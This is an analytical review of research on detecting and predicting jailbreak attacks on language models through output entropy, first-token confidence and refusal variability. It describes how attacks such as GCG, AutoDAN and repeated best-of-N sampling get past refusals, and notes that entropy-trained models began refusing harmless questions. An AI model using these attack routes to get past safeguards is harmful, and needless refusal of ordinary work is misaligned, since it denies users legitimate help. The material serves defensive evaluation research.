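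Reply length can also distort the evaluation by biasing the judge. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a bias shared by the uncertainty measure and the judge systematically skews the AUROC. They compared seven ways of judging answers to factual questions. The number of tokens in an answer was a competitive predictor of errors when the judge measured overlap in wording with a reference answer, but it ranked last when the judge was a language model. In a jailbreak study, a judge that tends to count long replies as harmful would likewise make summed entropy look like a good predictor of success.

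### Simplifying the prompt

Simplifying the prompts removed between 72% and 98% of the increase in entropy. For the bomb request on the 70B model, entropy fell almost to its original value (93.3 against 90.2), while for the white supremacist website request it stayed well above the value for the plain version (131.6 against 79.0). Steindl and colleagues suggest that, as a possible defence, the model could rewrite every prompt in plainer language before answering it.

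The fall in entropy doesn't show that the defence works, because Steindl and colleagues did not report whether the models refused the simplified prompts. If the models refused, their shorter replies would have lowered the summed entropy, and the defence would have worked even if uncertainty had nothing to do with it. If the models kept answering, the entropy would have fallen without any gain in safety. Counting refusals would distinguish the two cases.

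Changing a prompt can even help an attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt. On Microsoft's Phi-4 model, 24 in 100 attacks succeeded without the defence and 38 in 100 succeeded with it. The paper's hypothesis is that the noise leaves the meaning intact but can make a model comply if it was already close to doing so. Simplifying a prompt makes it cleaner rather than noisier, so it may not have this effect, but a developer would need to measure attack success to find out.

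### Reading only ten tokens

Rubenbauer and colleagues call their TokenSAR-based detector SENTRY, short for "semantic entropy-based attack recognition system". Despite the name, it doesn't compute semantic entropy, because it doesn't group replies by meaning. It scores a single reply of ten tokens.

The program first searches the ten tokens for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable to assist" and, if it finds one, classifies the attack as unsuccessful. It then computes the TokenSAR score of the same tokens. If the score is above the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts, the program reports a potentially successful attack. Because this threshold depends only on harmless prompts, a developer can set it without examples of attacks.

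Rubenbauer and colleagues expected safety-trained models to have low uncertainty for harmless prompts, which they answer routinely, and for plain harmful requests, which they have learned to refuse. They expected higher uncertainty for jailbreak prompts because these lead to text with little precedent in training. The main test used 50 prompts of each type. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the harmless prompts. The scores in the table are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the values.

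| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Attack | Plain requests answered | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
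| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

On the four Llama models and Mistral, attacks scored roughly three to eight times as high as harmless prompts. Reply length can't explain this, because the score covers at most ten tokens and the weights add up to 1. Rubenbauer and colleagues had first used 250 tokens, and the averages for Llama 3 were nearly the same as with ten (0.13 for harmless prompts, 0.11 for plain harmful requests and 0.45 for attacks). They also tested the 7B Llama 2 model that Steindl and colleagues had used, with a different attack and different requests, and the opening of its reply was clearly more uncertain after a jailbreak prompt. Length may still explain the 2024 figures, but not every increase in entropy under attack.

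A separate group, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), found a similar difference at the first token, where length has no effect, in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. They compared the first-token distributions for 1,000 randomly chosen harmless and attack prompts. There were usually one or two probable candidates after a harmless prompt and more after an attack, so the entropy was higher after an attack. Their attack datasets included only prompts that had succeeded, so the comparison is about detecting attacks, not predicting which ones will succeed.

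### Models that do not fit the pattern

Entropy did not usefully separate attacks from harmless prompts on Vicuna. The attacks scored slightly lower, although the keyword search counted 96% of them as successful, so a detector based on this score would have missed most of the attacks that worked. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute the result to Vicuna's poor safety training. They argue that the rise in entropy is a by-product of safety training and shouldn't be expected in a model without it.

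Mistral and DeepSeek R1 Distill are hard to reconcile with that explanation. The same keyword search counted Mistral as answering 62% of plain harmful requests and DeepSeek as answering 94%, so their safety training also looks weak, but both had much higher scores under attack. The search may be part of the problem. Rubenbauer and colleagues note that Mistral and Vicuna have no standard refusal phrase, so the search can count their refusals as answers. DeepSeek R1 Distill writes out its reasoning before it answers, so ten tokens are probably too few for a refusal to appear.

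If the counts for plain requests are even roughly right, Mistral answered most of the plain harmful requests. Its score on them was still only 0.14, about as low as for harmless prompts, and rose to 0.59 when the researchers added the attack. In that case, complying with a harmful request was not enough to raise the entropy, and the form of the attack prompt may explain the increase. The attack prompts were very long and full of inserted odd text, and unfamiliar text can raise entropy without any harmful request. Yang and colleagues raised it just by replacing the beginning of a model's output with random tokens.

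DeepSeek's high score may have an even simpler cause. The 25th and 75th percentiles of its attack scores were both 0.81, so at least half of the 50 attacks produced the same score to two decimal places. The model most likely began those replies with the same ten tokens, perhaps a standard way of starting its reasoning about this kind of prompt. In that case, the score would contain almost no information about the individual requests.

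On Falcon3 no attack succeeded, and the attack scores were low. This could mean that entropy rises only when an attack works, but a model that refuses with a stock phrase will have low entropy whatever the reason for the refusal. Three quarters of Falcon3's attacks scored 0.11 or less, while three quarters of the harmless prompts scored 0.12 or more. The harmless prompt therefore scored higher in at least 56% of pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC for detecting attacks was at most 0.44, which is worse than chance.

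The low scores for refusals may depend on the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models give for refusing, and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave none in 77% of its refusals and often followed a template. Across all the models studied, 70% of the rationales were ethical, as were 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's. A refusal that discusses the particular request could vary more in its wording and have higher entropy. But its first ten tokens might still be a stock phrase, so someone would have to measure whether SENTRY's scores for plain harmful requests rise on models that refuse this way.

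### Comparison with other detectors

Rubenbauer and colleagues compared SENTRY with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text, and with plain length-normalised entropy. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real positives) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

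A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The results for the test with 50 prompts of each type were as follows.

| Model | SENTRY | Llama Guard | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
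| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

SENTRY beat Llama Guard on every model except Vicuna, but the comparison put Llama Guard at a disadvantage. The replies were only ten tokens long, and Rubenbauer and colleagues say that Llama Guard needs a substantial amount of text. A harmful reply may open with a friendly, harmless sentence. Llama Guard flagged only 2% of the successful attacks on Llama 2, but this is weak evidence of how it would do with a full reply. The comparison does support the narrower claim that the probabilities of the first ten tokens can contain evidence of an attack before the text does.

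Length-normalised entropy is the fairer comparison, because it uses the same ten tokens as SENTRY but without the weights. On Llama 2, the two methods had the same precision (0.76) and recall (0.94). On the three Llama 3 models, recall was also equal, but SENTRY had higher precision. On Llama 3 8B, for example, precision was 0.72 with the weights and 0.53 without. The weights helped a great deal on Mistral but made results worse on Vicuna.

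Rubenbauer and colleagues also chose how to calculate the weights by looking at how well the scores separated harmless prompts from attacks. On Llama 3, with replies of up to 250 tokens, averaged word vectors gave 0.13 for harmless prompts and 0.45 for attacks, while another model for comparing sentences gave 0.19 and 0.31. They kept the word vectors, partly because of the wider gap. This is a reasonable way to develop a detector, but it can make results on the same kind of prompts look better than results on new prompts would.

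A larger test used 200 prompts of each type, based on XSTest, a dataset that includes harmless questions that look dangerous. For successful attacks, SENTRY's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the four Llama models and Mistral, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. Llama Guard, again with ten tokens, scored lower on all seven. For everything else, including failed attacks, Llama Guard did better on three of the models. The results suggest the separation was not an accident of the original 50 requests. But the researchers used the same attack methods on the new requests, so the results don't show that it holds for other kinds of attack.

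### How the choice of attacks and the judge affect the result

The experiments contain too few failed attacks to test whether entropy predicts success. Rubenbauer and colleagues tried nine ready-made attack methods on Llama 3 and checked 50 replies to each by hand. They chose the method with the most successes, 47 out of 50, while the others had between 1 and 39. That method had little effect on Llama 2, so they switched to another that worked there. Choosing effective attacks makes sense for a detector of dangerous prompts, but on the seven models other than Falcon3, only 8 of the 350 attacks in the main test counted as failures. The rejected methods failed more often, so they would have been more useful for comparing failures with successes.

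The keyword search is another problem. The researchers chose it after testing two alternatives. A judge based on reply length worked only for some models, and a language model refused to classify 33 of 50 harmful replies. But the attack used on most of the models told them not to use common refusal words, including "cannot" and "unable", which also appear in the phrases the search looks for. A model that obeyed this instruction and still declined would have counted as jailbroken. The attack could also make a model begin with a set phrase. Rubenbauer and colleagues observed that models sometimes produce such a phrase and then refuse, and ten tokens may be too few to include that refusal. On Llama 3, the search counted all 50 attacks as successful, three more than the manual check did.

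The judge's label and the score are also based on the same ten tokens. A stock refusal contains the keywords and tends to have low entropy because the model has learned it well. The keyword search wrongly labels an unusual refusal a success, and such refusals tend to have higher entropy. This would make entropy look better at predicting success than it is, which is the kind of shared bias that Santilli and colleagues warn about. Judging the full reply, and having people check some of the judge's decisions, would avoid most of this bias.

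### A threshold that flags one harmless prompt in four

SENTRY's threshold is the 75th percentile of harmless prompts, so it flags one in four of the harmless prompts used to set it. On Llama 3 it caught all 50 attacks with a precision of 0.72, which implies about 19 false alarms. About 12 or 13 of these would have been harmless prompts, and the rest plain harmful requests that the model had refused. Rubenbauer and colleagues describe the threshold as cautious because it accepts more false alarms to catch more attacks. In a deployed system, where most prompts are harmless, it would produce many false alarms.

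The threshold also depends on which harmless prompts a developer uses. Rubenbauer and colleagues ran Llama 3 on 2,000 prompts from a public dataset of mostly harmless conversations and removed those the model refused. The interquartile mean of the rest was 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the original 50. The original threshold of 0.21 is below the new mean, so it would probably have flagged more than half of the new harmless prompts, although the researchers conclude that the values from 50 prompts generalise fairly well.

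A developer could set a new threshold at 0.34, the 75th percentile of the larger sample, which would bring the false-positive rate back to one in four. However, a quarter of the attacks on Llama 3 had scored 0.33 or less, so the new threshold would miss at least a quarter of them. Llama 3 was one of the models where SENTRY had separated attacks from harmless prompts most clearly.

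## First-token confidence and the effect of safety training

Chen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts usually made a model less confident in its first token than harmless prompts did, so they flag a prompt when the most probable first token has a low probability. On Llama 2 7B, this pattern held for every type of attack they reported. The main exception in research on the first token alone is Vicuna, the model on which SENTRY also failed. On Vicuna 13B, one type of attack made the model more confident than harmless prompts did in about 95% of comparisons, so a detector that looks for low confidence would do much worse than guessing on that attack.

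### How the detector works

The detector puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" in front of the user's prompt and adjusts the temperature before measuring the first-token probability. This can change which of two prompts gives the higher probability.

Chen and colleagues added the temperature because some models give their top first token a probability close to 1 whatever the prompt. As examples, they give one harmless prompt and one attack on Llama 2 7B, both with the instruction in place. At temperature 1, the top probability was about 0.99998 for both, but 0.000003 higher for the attack. At temperature 1.25, it was 0.000015 higher for the harmless prompt. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the top probability is close to 1 for both attacks and harmless prompts.

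The main tests used the 7B and 13B versions of three open chat models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. Other groups made Vicuna and Guanaco by fine-tuning Meta's base models on conversations, without the dedicated safety training that Meta gave Llama 2's chat versions. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the harmless prompts came from three public collections of conversations, reasoning problems and language tasks. The AUROC measures how well confidence distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts, not whether the attacks succeed. A value above 0.5 means that attacks tended to get lower confidence than harmless prompts.

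### The same attack with opposite effects

The sign changes most clearly for AutoDAN, an automated method that produces readable attack prompts. The middle column uses the first-token probability with temperature scaling but no added instruction.

| Model | First token only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 |
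| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Temperature scaling has little to do with the pattern. Without it, the AUROC was 0.87 on Llama 2 7B and 0.16 on Vicuna 7B.

A developer could reverse the rule for Vicuna and flag prompts with unusually high confidence. This would detect AutoDAN well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95. But whether jailbreak prompts have higher or lower confidence also depends on the attack. The next table gives the first-token AUROC for the three 7B models, again with temperature scaling only. GCG and MAC are automated attacks that add unreadable text to a request, while AdvPrompter and PAIR use a language model to write the attack. Cipher uses encoded text. Chen and colleagues sorted 28 hand-written attacks according to Wei and colleagues' two hypotheses.

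| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| MAC | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| AutoDAN | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| AdvPrompter | Too few successes | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| PAIR | 0.95 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| Cipher | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Hand-written, competing objectives | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Hand-written, mismatched generalization | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

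No single rule based on first-token confidence detects every attack on Vicuna 7B. A detector that looks for low confidence would catch AdvPrompter and Cipher but miss GCG, and one that looks for high confidence would do the opposite. Guanaco 7B has a similar problem with different attacks, and only Llama 2 7B gives a consistent result.

Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons why attacks lower a model's confidence. An attack may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the input, refusals may still have some probability even when the model complies, and attack prompts may be unlike the training data. The first and third reasons should apply to Vicuna as well as Llama 2. The second could explain why the effect is weaker on a model with little safety training, but not why an attack would make the model more confident than a harmless prompt does.

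The way some attacks work may explain this. Chen and colleagues describe GCG and AutoDAN as searches for a prompt that makes a chosen harmful output as probable as possible. The detector reads the probability of that output's first token, so a completely successful search would push the confidence towards 1. On a model with strong safety training, the search may stop while refusals still have some probability, which would leave the confidence lower.

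This explanation accounts for GCG on Llama 2 and Vicuna but not on Guanaco, which had an AUROC of 0.96 despite having no dedicated safety training. Hand-written prompts that dictate how the reply should begin show the same difference between Vicuna and Guanaco. Three of them had AUROCs of 0.03, 0.17 and 0.34 on Vicuna 7B, and 0.98, 0.92 and 0.67 on Guanaco 7B. The prompts were of the same type, so the models must differ in how they respond to them or in how confidently they begin ordinary answers. An AUROC can't distinguish these possibilities because it only compares the two groups of prompts with each other.

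### Does the full method still measure uncertainty?

The added instruction, a single sentence that contains no information about the request, accounts for almost all of the recovery on Vicuna 7B. For AutoDAN, the instruction alone raised the AUROC from below chance (0.16) to above it (0.79), and adding temperature scaling raised it to 0.80.

Chen and colleagues examined which parts of the input influenced Vicuna's first token and found that the instruction had more influence when the prompt was harmless. They conclude that the instruction raises confidence on harmless prompts, while attack prompts draw the model's attention away from it. If so, the full method partly measures how easily another instruction can affect the start of the reply. This may help detect attacks, but it is different from the model's uncertainty about the original prompt.

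The method is defensible because developers routinely put instructions in front of user prompts. If a deployed model always runs with this sentence, the measured confidence is that system's ordinary confidence. But adding the sentence does change the system. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, while the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, fell slightly from 0.5 to 0.4.

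The explanation for the temperature scaling is less convincing. Chen and colleagues argue that temperatures above 1 help because the probabilities of the less likely tokens are more even after an attack. But the best temperature for the full method was 0.79 on Guanaco 13B and 0.35 on Vicuna 13B, the model with the largest recovery. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution instead of flattening it. They separated the effects of the instruction and the temperature only on the 7B models, so it is unclear how much each contributed on Vicuna 13B.

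Another version of the detector replaces the written instruction with a list of numbers that the researchers train on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. The training pushes the model towards complete certainty about the first token for harmless prompts and towards equal probabilities for every token for attacks. This raised the AUROC for AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B to 0.997. It also reached 0.93 on Cipher, which was not in the training examples. Because the researchers trained the first-token probabilities to separate attacks from harmless prompts, the result doesn't show that attacks naturally make the model uncertain.

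The full method also worked on attacks transferred to two other models, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on Llama 3 8B and 0.94 to 0.96 on ChatGPT 3.5. Those comparisons leave out first-token confidence without the instruction, so they do not show whether it would have been higher or lower for attacks. When Chen and colleagues averaged confidence over up to ten tokens instead of using only the first, they detected AutoDAN attacks less well on all three 7B models.

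### Why a trained refusal is confident

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in very similar words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals from Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, began with "I'm sorry, but I". *From Threat to Tool* (2025) counted the first five tokens of safe replies to 2,000 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1's five most common openings all began with "I can't" and accounted for 857 replies. Mistral's five most common accounted for 483 and included less direct phrases such as "It's important to note that".

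The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how training can concentrate probability on so few phrases. Developers give each reply a reward, but they also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The training therefore maximises

E[R(x, t)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the reward for output t to prompt x, π is the model's distribution over outputs, π_ref is the reference model's distribution and β is the strength of the penalty. Biéchy and colleagues use the standard solution:

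π(t | x) = π_ref(t | x) · exp(R(x, t)/β) / Z(x),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose the reference model gives two refusals the same probability, but one earns 0.5 more reward. If β is 0.1, that refusal becomes e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as the other. The model would almost always use the same wording, even though both replies refuse the request. Its low entropy would reflect a preference for one phrase as well as for refusing. Real training only approximates this solution, and supervised examples that repeat a stock phrase can have a similar effect without any reward.

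### Lower entropy in refusals and its use as a reward

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the entropy of refusals with that of harmful replies. They tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and averaged token-level entropy over each reply. They then trained the models further, rewarding low entropy. The table gives the mean entropies before that training and the average success rate of 20 attack methods before and after it.

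| Model | Safe replies | Harmful replies | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 17.2% | 0.1% |

Unlike Chen's comparison, this one bears on whether attacks succeed, because it separates harmful replies from safe ones when the model is under attack. Reply length probably doesn't explain the gap. The scores are per-token averages, which usually fell as replies got longer in the work of Yang, Vashurin and their colleagues. If harmful replies were longer than refusals, length would have reduced the gap.

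The entropies of harmful and safe replies still overlap a great deal. Shen and colleagues report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.57 on Llama 3.1 and 0.30 on Llama 3.2. This statistic is the largest possible difference between the shares of harmful and safe replies that any one threshold flags. A threshold that caught 80% of harmful replies would therefore flag at least 23% of safe replies on Llama 3.1 and about 50% on Llama 3.2. A threshold also wouldn't transfer well between models, since safe replies from Qwen2.5 3B had nearly the same mean entropy as harmful replies from Qwen2.5 7B.

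The training method needs no labels for which replies are safe. For each of 15,000 prompts, the model generates four replies, and each receives its negative average entropy as a reward:

r = −H̄(reply | prompt).

The program compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, then adjusts the model to make lower-entropy replies more probable. If those replies are mostly refusals, the model learns to refuse more often. As it does, the refusals become more predictable and continue to receive high rewards.

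When Shen and colleagues instead rewarded high entropy, attack success rose from 15.7% to 27.9% on Llama 3.1 and from 15.3% to 23.7% on Qwen2.5 3B. Random rewards had almost no effect. These experiments are better evidence than the table of entropies alone because the rewards compare replies to the same prompt. An unusual prompt can raise the entropy of all four replies, but that alone doesn't explain why training on the lowest-entropy ones makes the model safer.

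Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models "know" when they should refuse. The training results support the more modest conclusion that the most predictable reply to a harmful request is often a refusal. After training, Llama 3.2 answered one attack with "I can't fulfill that request", which is also the second most common opening in the count for Llama 3.1. A reward for low entropy would favor a familiar phrase like this whether or not the model had recognized the harm.

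With longer training, the models occasionally began to refuse harmless questions, and their performance on mathematics improved at first and then declined. Shen and colleagues therefore report results from step 30, before these problems became severe. Rewarding low entropy should not have made refusals spread to harmless questions if low entropy were specifically a sign of a harmful request.

### Jailbreaks as a partial return to the reference model

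The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests how a jailbreak might raise entropy. A larger β keeps a model closer to its reference model. Biéchy and colleagues propose that some jailbreak-like changes to a prompt act as if the model had been trained with a larger β. The prompt would weaken the effect of the reward and make the distribution flatter.

The researchers tested this on four reasoning models with three kinds of rewriting based on jailbreak techniques. Adding a random suffix raised the entropy of the answers by 11.8% on average, while the two more substantial rewritings raised it by 47.7% and 64.6%. The models' written reasoning also became more varied on the three models where the researchers could read it. The rewritings did not significantly reduce accuracy on easy mathematics problems, which counts against the idea that they only add noise.

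All the questions were harmless, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model stops refusing. Biéchy and colleagues also say that their results fit a return towards the reference model but don't establish it. Other changes to the output distribution could raise entropy and make the reasoning more varied.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't imply that entropy rises steadily as a jailbreak becomes stronger. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 20% of the time and complies 80% of the time, and a refusal earns 1 more unit of reward. The formula gives these results:

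| β | Probability of refusing | Entropy of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.18 bits |
| 1 | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| Very large | 20% | 0.72 bits |

As β grows, the probability of refusing keeps falling, but the entropy rises and then falls. Biéchy and colleagues argue that confidence decreases, but their argument applies only while the most probable answer stays the same. A jailbreak that takes the model from usually refusing to usually answering doesn't meet that condition. A weak attack could therefore produce higher entropy than a strong one, even though both move the model towards its reference.

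### When the stock refusal is missing

A simpler explanation for high entropy after an attack is that stock refusals are unusually predictable, so a reply without one may have higher entropy just because its text is less familiar. Entropy could therefore be high even if the model were certain to comply.

The entropy of the first token can be split to show the difference. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists the tokens most likely to begin a given model's refusals and adds up their probabilities. If the total is P, the entropy is

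H = h(P) + P · H_refusal + (1 − P) · H_other,

where h(P) is the entropy of the choice between the two groups of tokens, H_refusal is the entropy among refusal openings and H_other is the entropy among the rest. Only h(P) reflects the conflict between refusing and not refusing, and it can never exceed 1 bit.

Suppose first-token entropy is 0.2 bits among refusal openings and 1.5 bits among other openings. A model that always refuses then has an entropy of 0.2 bits, and one that never refuses has 1.5 bits, although there is no uncertainty about whether either will refuse. A model that refuses half the time has 1.85 bits, of which 1 bit comes from uncertainty about whether it will refuse. An attack that removed refusals completely would still raise entropy from 0.2 to 1.5 bits, which is most of the increase to 1.85. P can therefore distinguish a model that never refuses from one that refuses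 half the time, but first-token entropy alone can't do so reliably.

This explanation fits the gap that Shen and colleagues found. They compared the entropy of safe and harmful replies to attacks, but did not include ordinary answers to harmless prompts. Their comparison can therefore show that refusals are predictable, but not that harmful answers are more uncertain than ordinary ones. If the missing stock refusal fully explained the gap, answers to harmless prompts should also have high entropy, because they lack a stock refusal too.

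On the Llama models, attacks usually produce more uncertainty than harmless prompts. In Rubenbauer and colleagues' test of Llama 3 8B, the openings of harmless answers were almost as predictable as refusals, and responses to attacks were less predictable than both. Chen and colleagues likewise found lower confidence for attacks than for harmless prompts on Llama 2 7B. Harmless answers don't begin with a refusal either, so something besides the loss of a refusal must have raised uncertainty for the attacks. It could be a conflict between refusing and complying, as Shen and colleagues suggest, or the unusual form of the attack prompts. Biéchy and colleagues found higher entropy for rewritten harmless questions, which shows that form can raise entropy even when the model would not have refused the original question.

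Weakly aligned models provide another check. If a model has no well-practised refusal, an attack should not raise its entropy much. Vicuna's results agree with this in SENTRY and, for AutoDAN and GCG, in Chen's tests. But a prediction of a small increase does not explain an AUROC of 0.03. It also doesn't fit Guanaco 7B, where GCG clearly lowered confidence, or Mistral, whose SENTRY score rose about fourfold under attack even though the model appeared to answer most plain harmful requests.

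*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) isolates the effect of stock refusals by fine-tuning base models on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. These responses gave a stock refusal followed by reasons, only the reasons, or only the refusal. All three versions complied with at most 6% of plainly worded harmful requests, but the models trained on stock refusals refused more harmless questions that looked harmful. On one set of such questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% after training on reasons alone, 48% after training on refusals alone, and 39% after training on refusals with reasons.

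Adding stock refusals to training responses that gave reasons had almost no effect on vulnerability to jailbreaks. Across four benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of 20% of requests after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on refusals with reasons. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 15% and 16%. After training on stock refusals alone, the rates were higher, at 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral. These were base models with a small amount of safety training, so the effect could differ in a commercial chatbot. The stock phrase made these models refuse more harmless questions without making them noticeably more resistant to jailbreaks. Learning a fixed phrase probably also makes refusals more predictable. If so, the low entropy of those refusals would not by itself be a sign of resistance.

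## When the same prompt is sometimes refused and sometimes answered

A model that usually refuses a harmful request may still answer it on another run. Wu and colleagues describe this with the compliance probability, the chance that one sampled reply to a given prompt complies instead of refusing:

π(x) = E[C(Y)].

Here Y is a sampled reply to the prompt x, and C(Y) is 1 if the reply complies and 0 if it refuses. If 2 of 40 sampled replies comply, the prompt's estimated compliance probability is 0.05.

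### Why uncertainty about the decision rises and then falls

The entropy of the choice between refusing and complying depends only on π:

h(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π).

At π = 0.05 the two terms are 0.216 and 0.070, which add up to an entropy of 0.286 bits. At π = 0.95 the two terms swap, so the entropy is the same. It peaks at 1 bit when π is 0.5. The table also gives the chance that at least one of eight independent tries succeeds and the chance that all eight succeed.

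| Compliance probability | Entropy of the decision | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 0.08 | Almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 bits | 0.34 | Almost 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 0.286 bits | Almost 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 bits | Almost 1 | 0.92 |

This entropy is the same for a prompt that works 5% of the time as for one that works 95% of the time, so no threshold on it can separate the two. The correlation between entropy and vulnerability in a study therefore depends on which prompts the researchers include. Entropy ranks prompts perfectly by vulnerability if their compliance probabilities are all below 0.5, as they are for most plain harmful requests, and in exactly the reverse order if they are all above 0.5, as they might be for very effective attacks.

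### How often refusals change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary when the prompt stays the same. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were given 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Each model responded to each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 replies.

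On Llama 3.1 8B, the five seeds produced different labels for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Some label changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the replies to 9 of them inconsistently. Using three labels instead of two also increased the count. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

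Instability varied by topic. Of 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% fell below Larsen's threshold for stability, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Instability may therefore partly reflect how clearly the safety training treats a topic as harmful, rather than how well an attacker has disguised a request.

Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. The entropy curve predicts this for plain requests, since models refuse most of them. The correlation is also partly a product of the method, because Larsen calculated both quantities from the same 20 labels. A request that the model always refuses has perfect stability by definition, and a few compliant replies can only lower it. The result provides little evidence about strong attacks, for which more compliance should eventually mean more stability.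 A comparison of the four models hints at this, since Gemma 3 12B had the most stable decisions and the lowest refusal rate.

### What repeated attempts change

An attacker who can retry a prompt doesn't need a high probability of compliance on each try. If that probability is 0.001, the entropy of the model's decision to comply or refuse is only 0.011 bits, but the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 0.63. A model can therefore look almost certain to refuse and still be jailbroken by repeated tries.

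Larsen estimated how many tries it would take, on average, to get full compliance from each of the 454 combinations of model and request that produced it at least once. The median was two. This figure leaves out the other 3,050 combinations, some of which might have produced a harmful answer after 50 or 500 tries.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as jailbroken only if all k tries succeed, whereas the usual rule requires only one success. Under the stricter rule, the expected success rate is the average of pᵏ over the requests, where p is the probability that a single try succeeds. This rate falls as k grows, whereas the usual rate rises. With eight tries, the outcome is most uncertain when p is about 0.08 if one success is enough, and when p is about 0.92 if all eight must succeed. The prompts whose outcomes are hardest to predict therefore differ between the two rules, even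 though the model's behavior is the same.

The effect of repetition also depends on how much the probability varies from one request to another. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) added random noise to the numerical form of harmful prompts and sampled replies from five open models. The success rates were roughly log-normal across requests (their logarithms followed a bell curve). For Qwen2.5 7B, the fitted values imply a median success rate of about 1.2%, with about two-thirds of requests between 0.2% and 7%. For the 3B version, the range is only 2.7% to 8%. Biroli adjusted the noise separately for each model, so the spreads are more informative than the medians.

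With so much variation, the model answers the easy requests within a few tries, and mostly hard ones remain. Earlier work had described the share of requests still refused after N tries as a power law, which falls by the same factor each time N doubles. Biroli found that the fall became steeper, from about 7% per doubling at two tries to roughly 75% after a hundred or more. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which implies a power law for large N. Biroli fitted both the log-normal and Beta models to 100 tries on Qwen2.5 7B and extrapolated to 10,000. The predicted share still refused was off by a factor of about 1.2 with the log-normal model and 1.9 with the Beta model.

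These success rates are not rates of real harm. In a blind audit of replies from Qwen2.5 3B, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's positive labels, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. The log-normal model also extrapolated better with the stricter labels, so the conclusion about its shape is better supported than any particular percentage.

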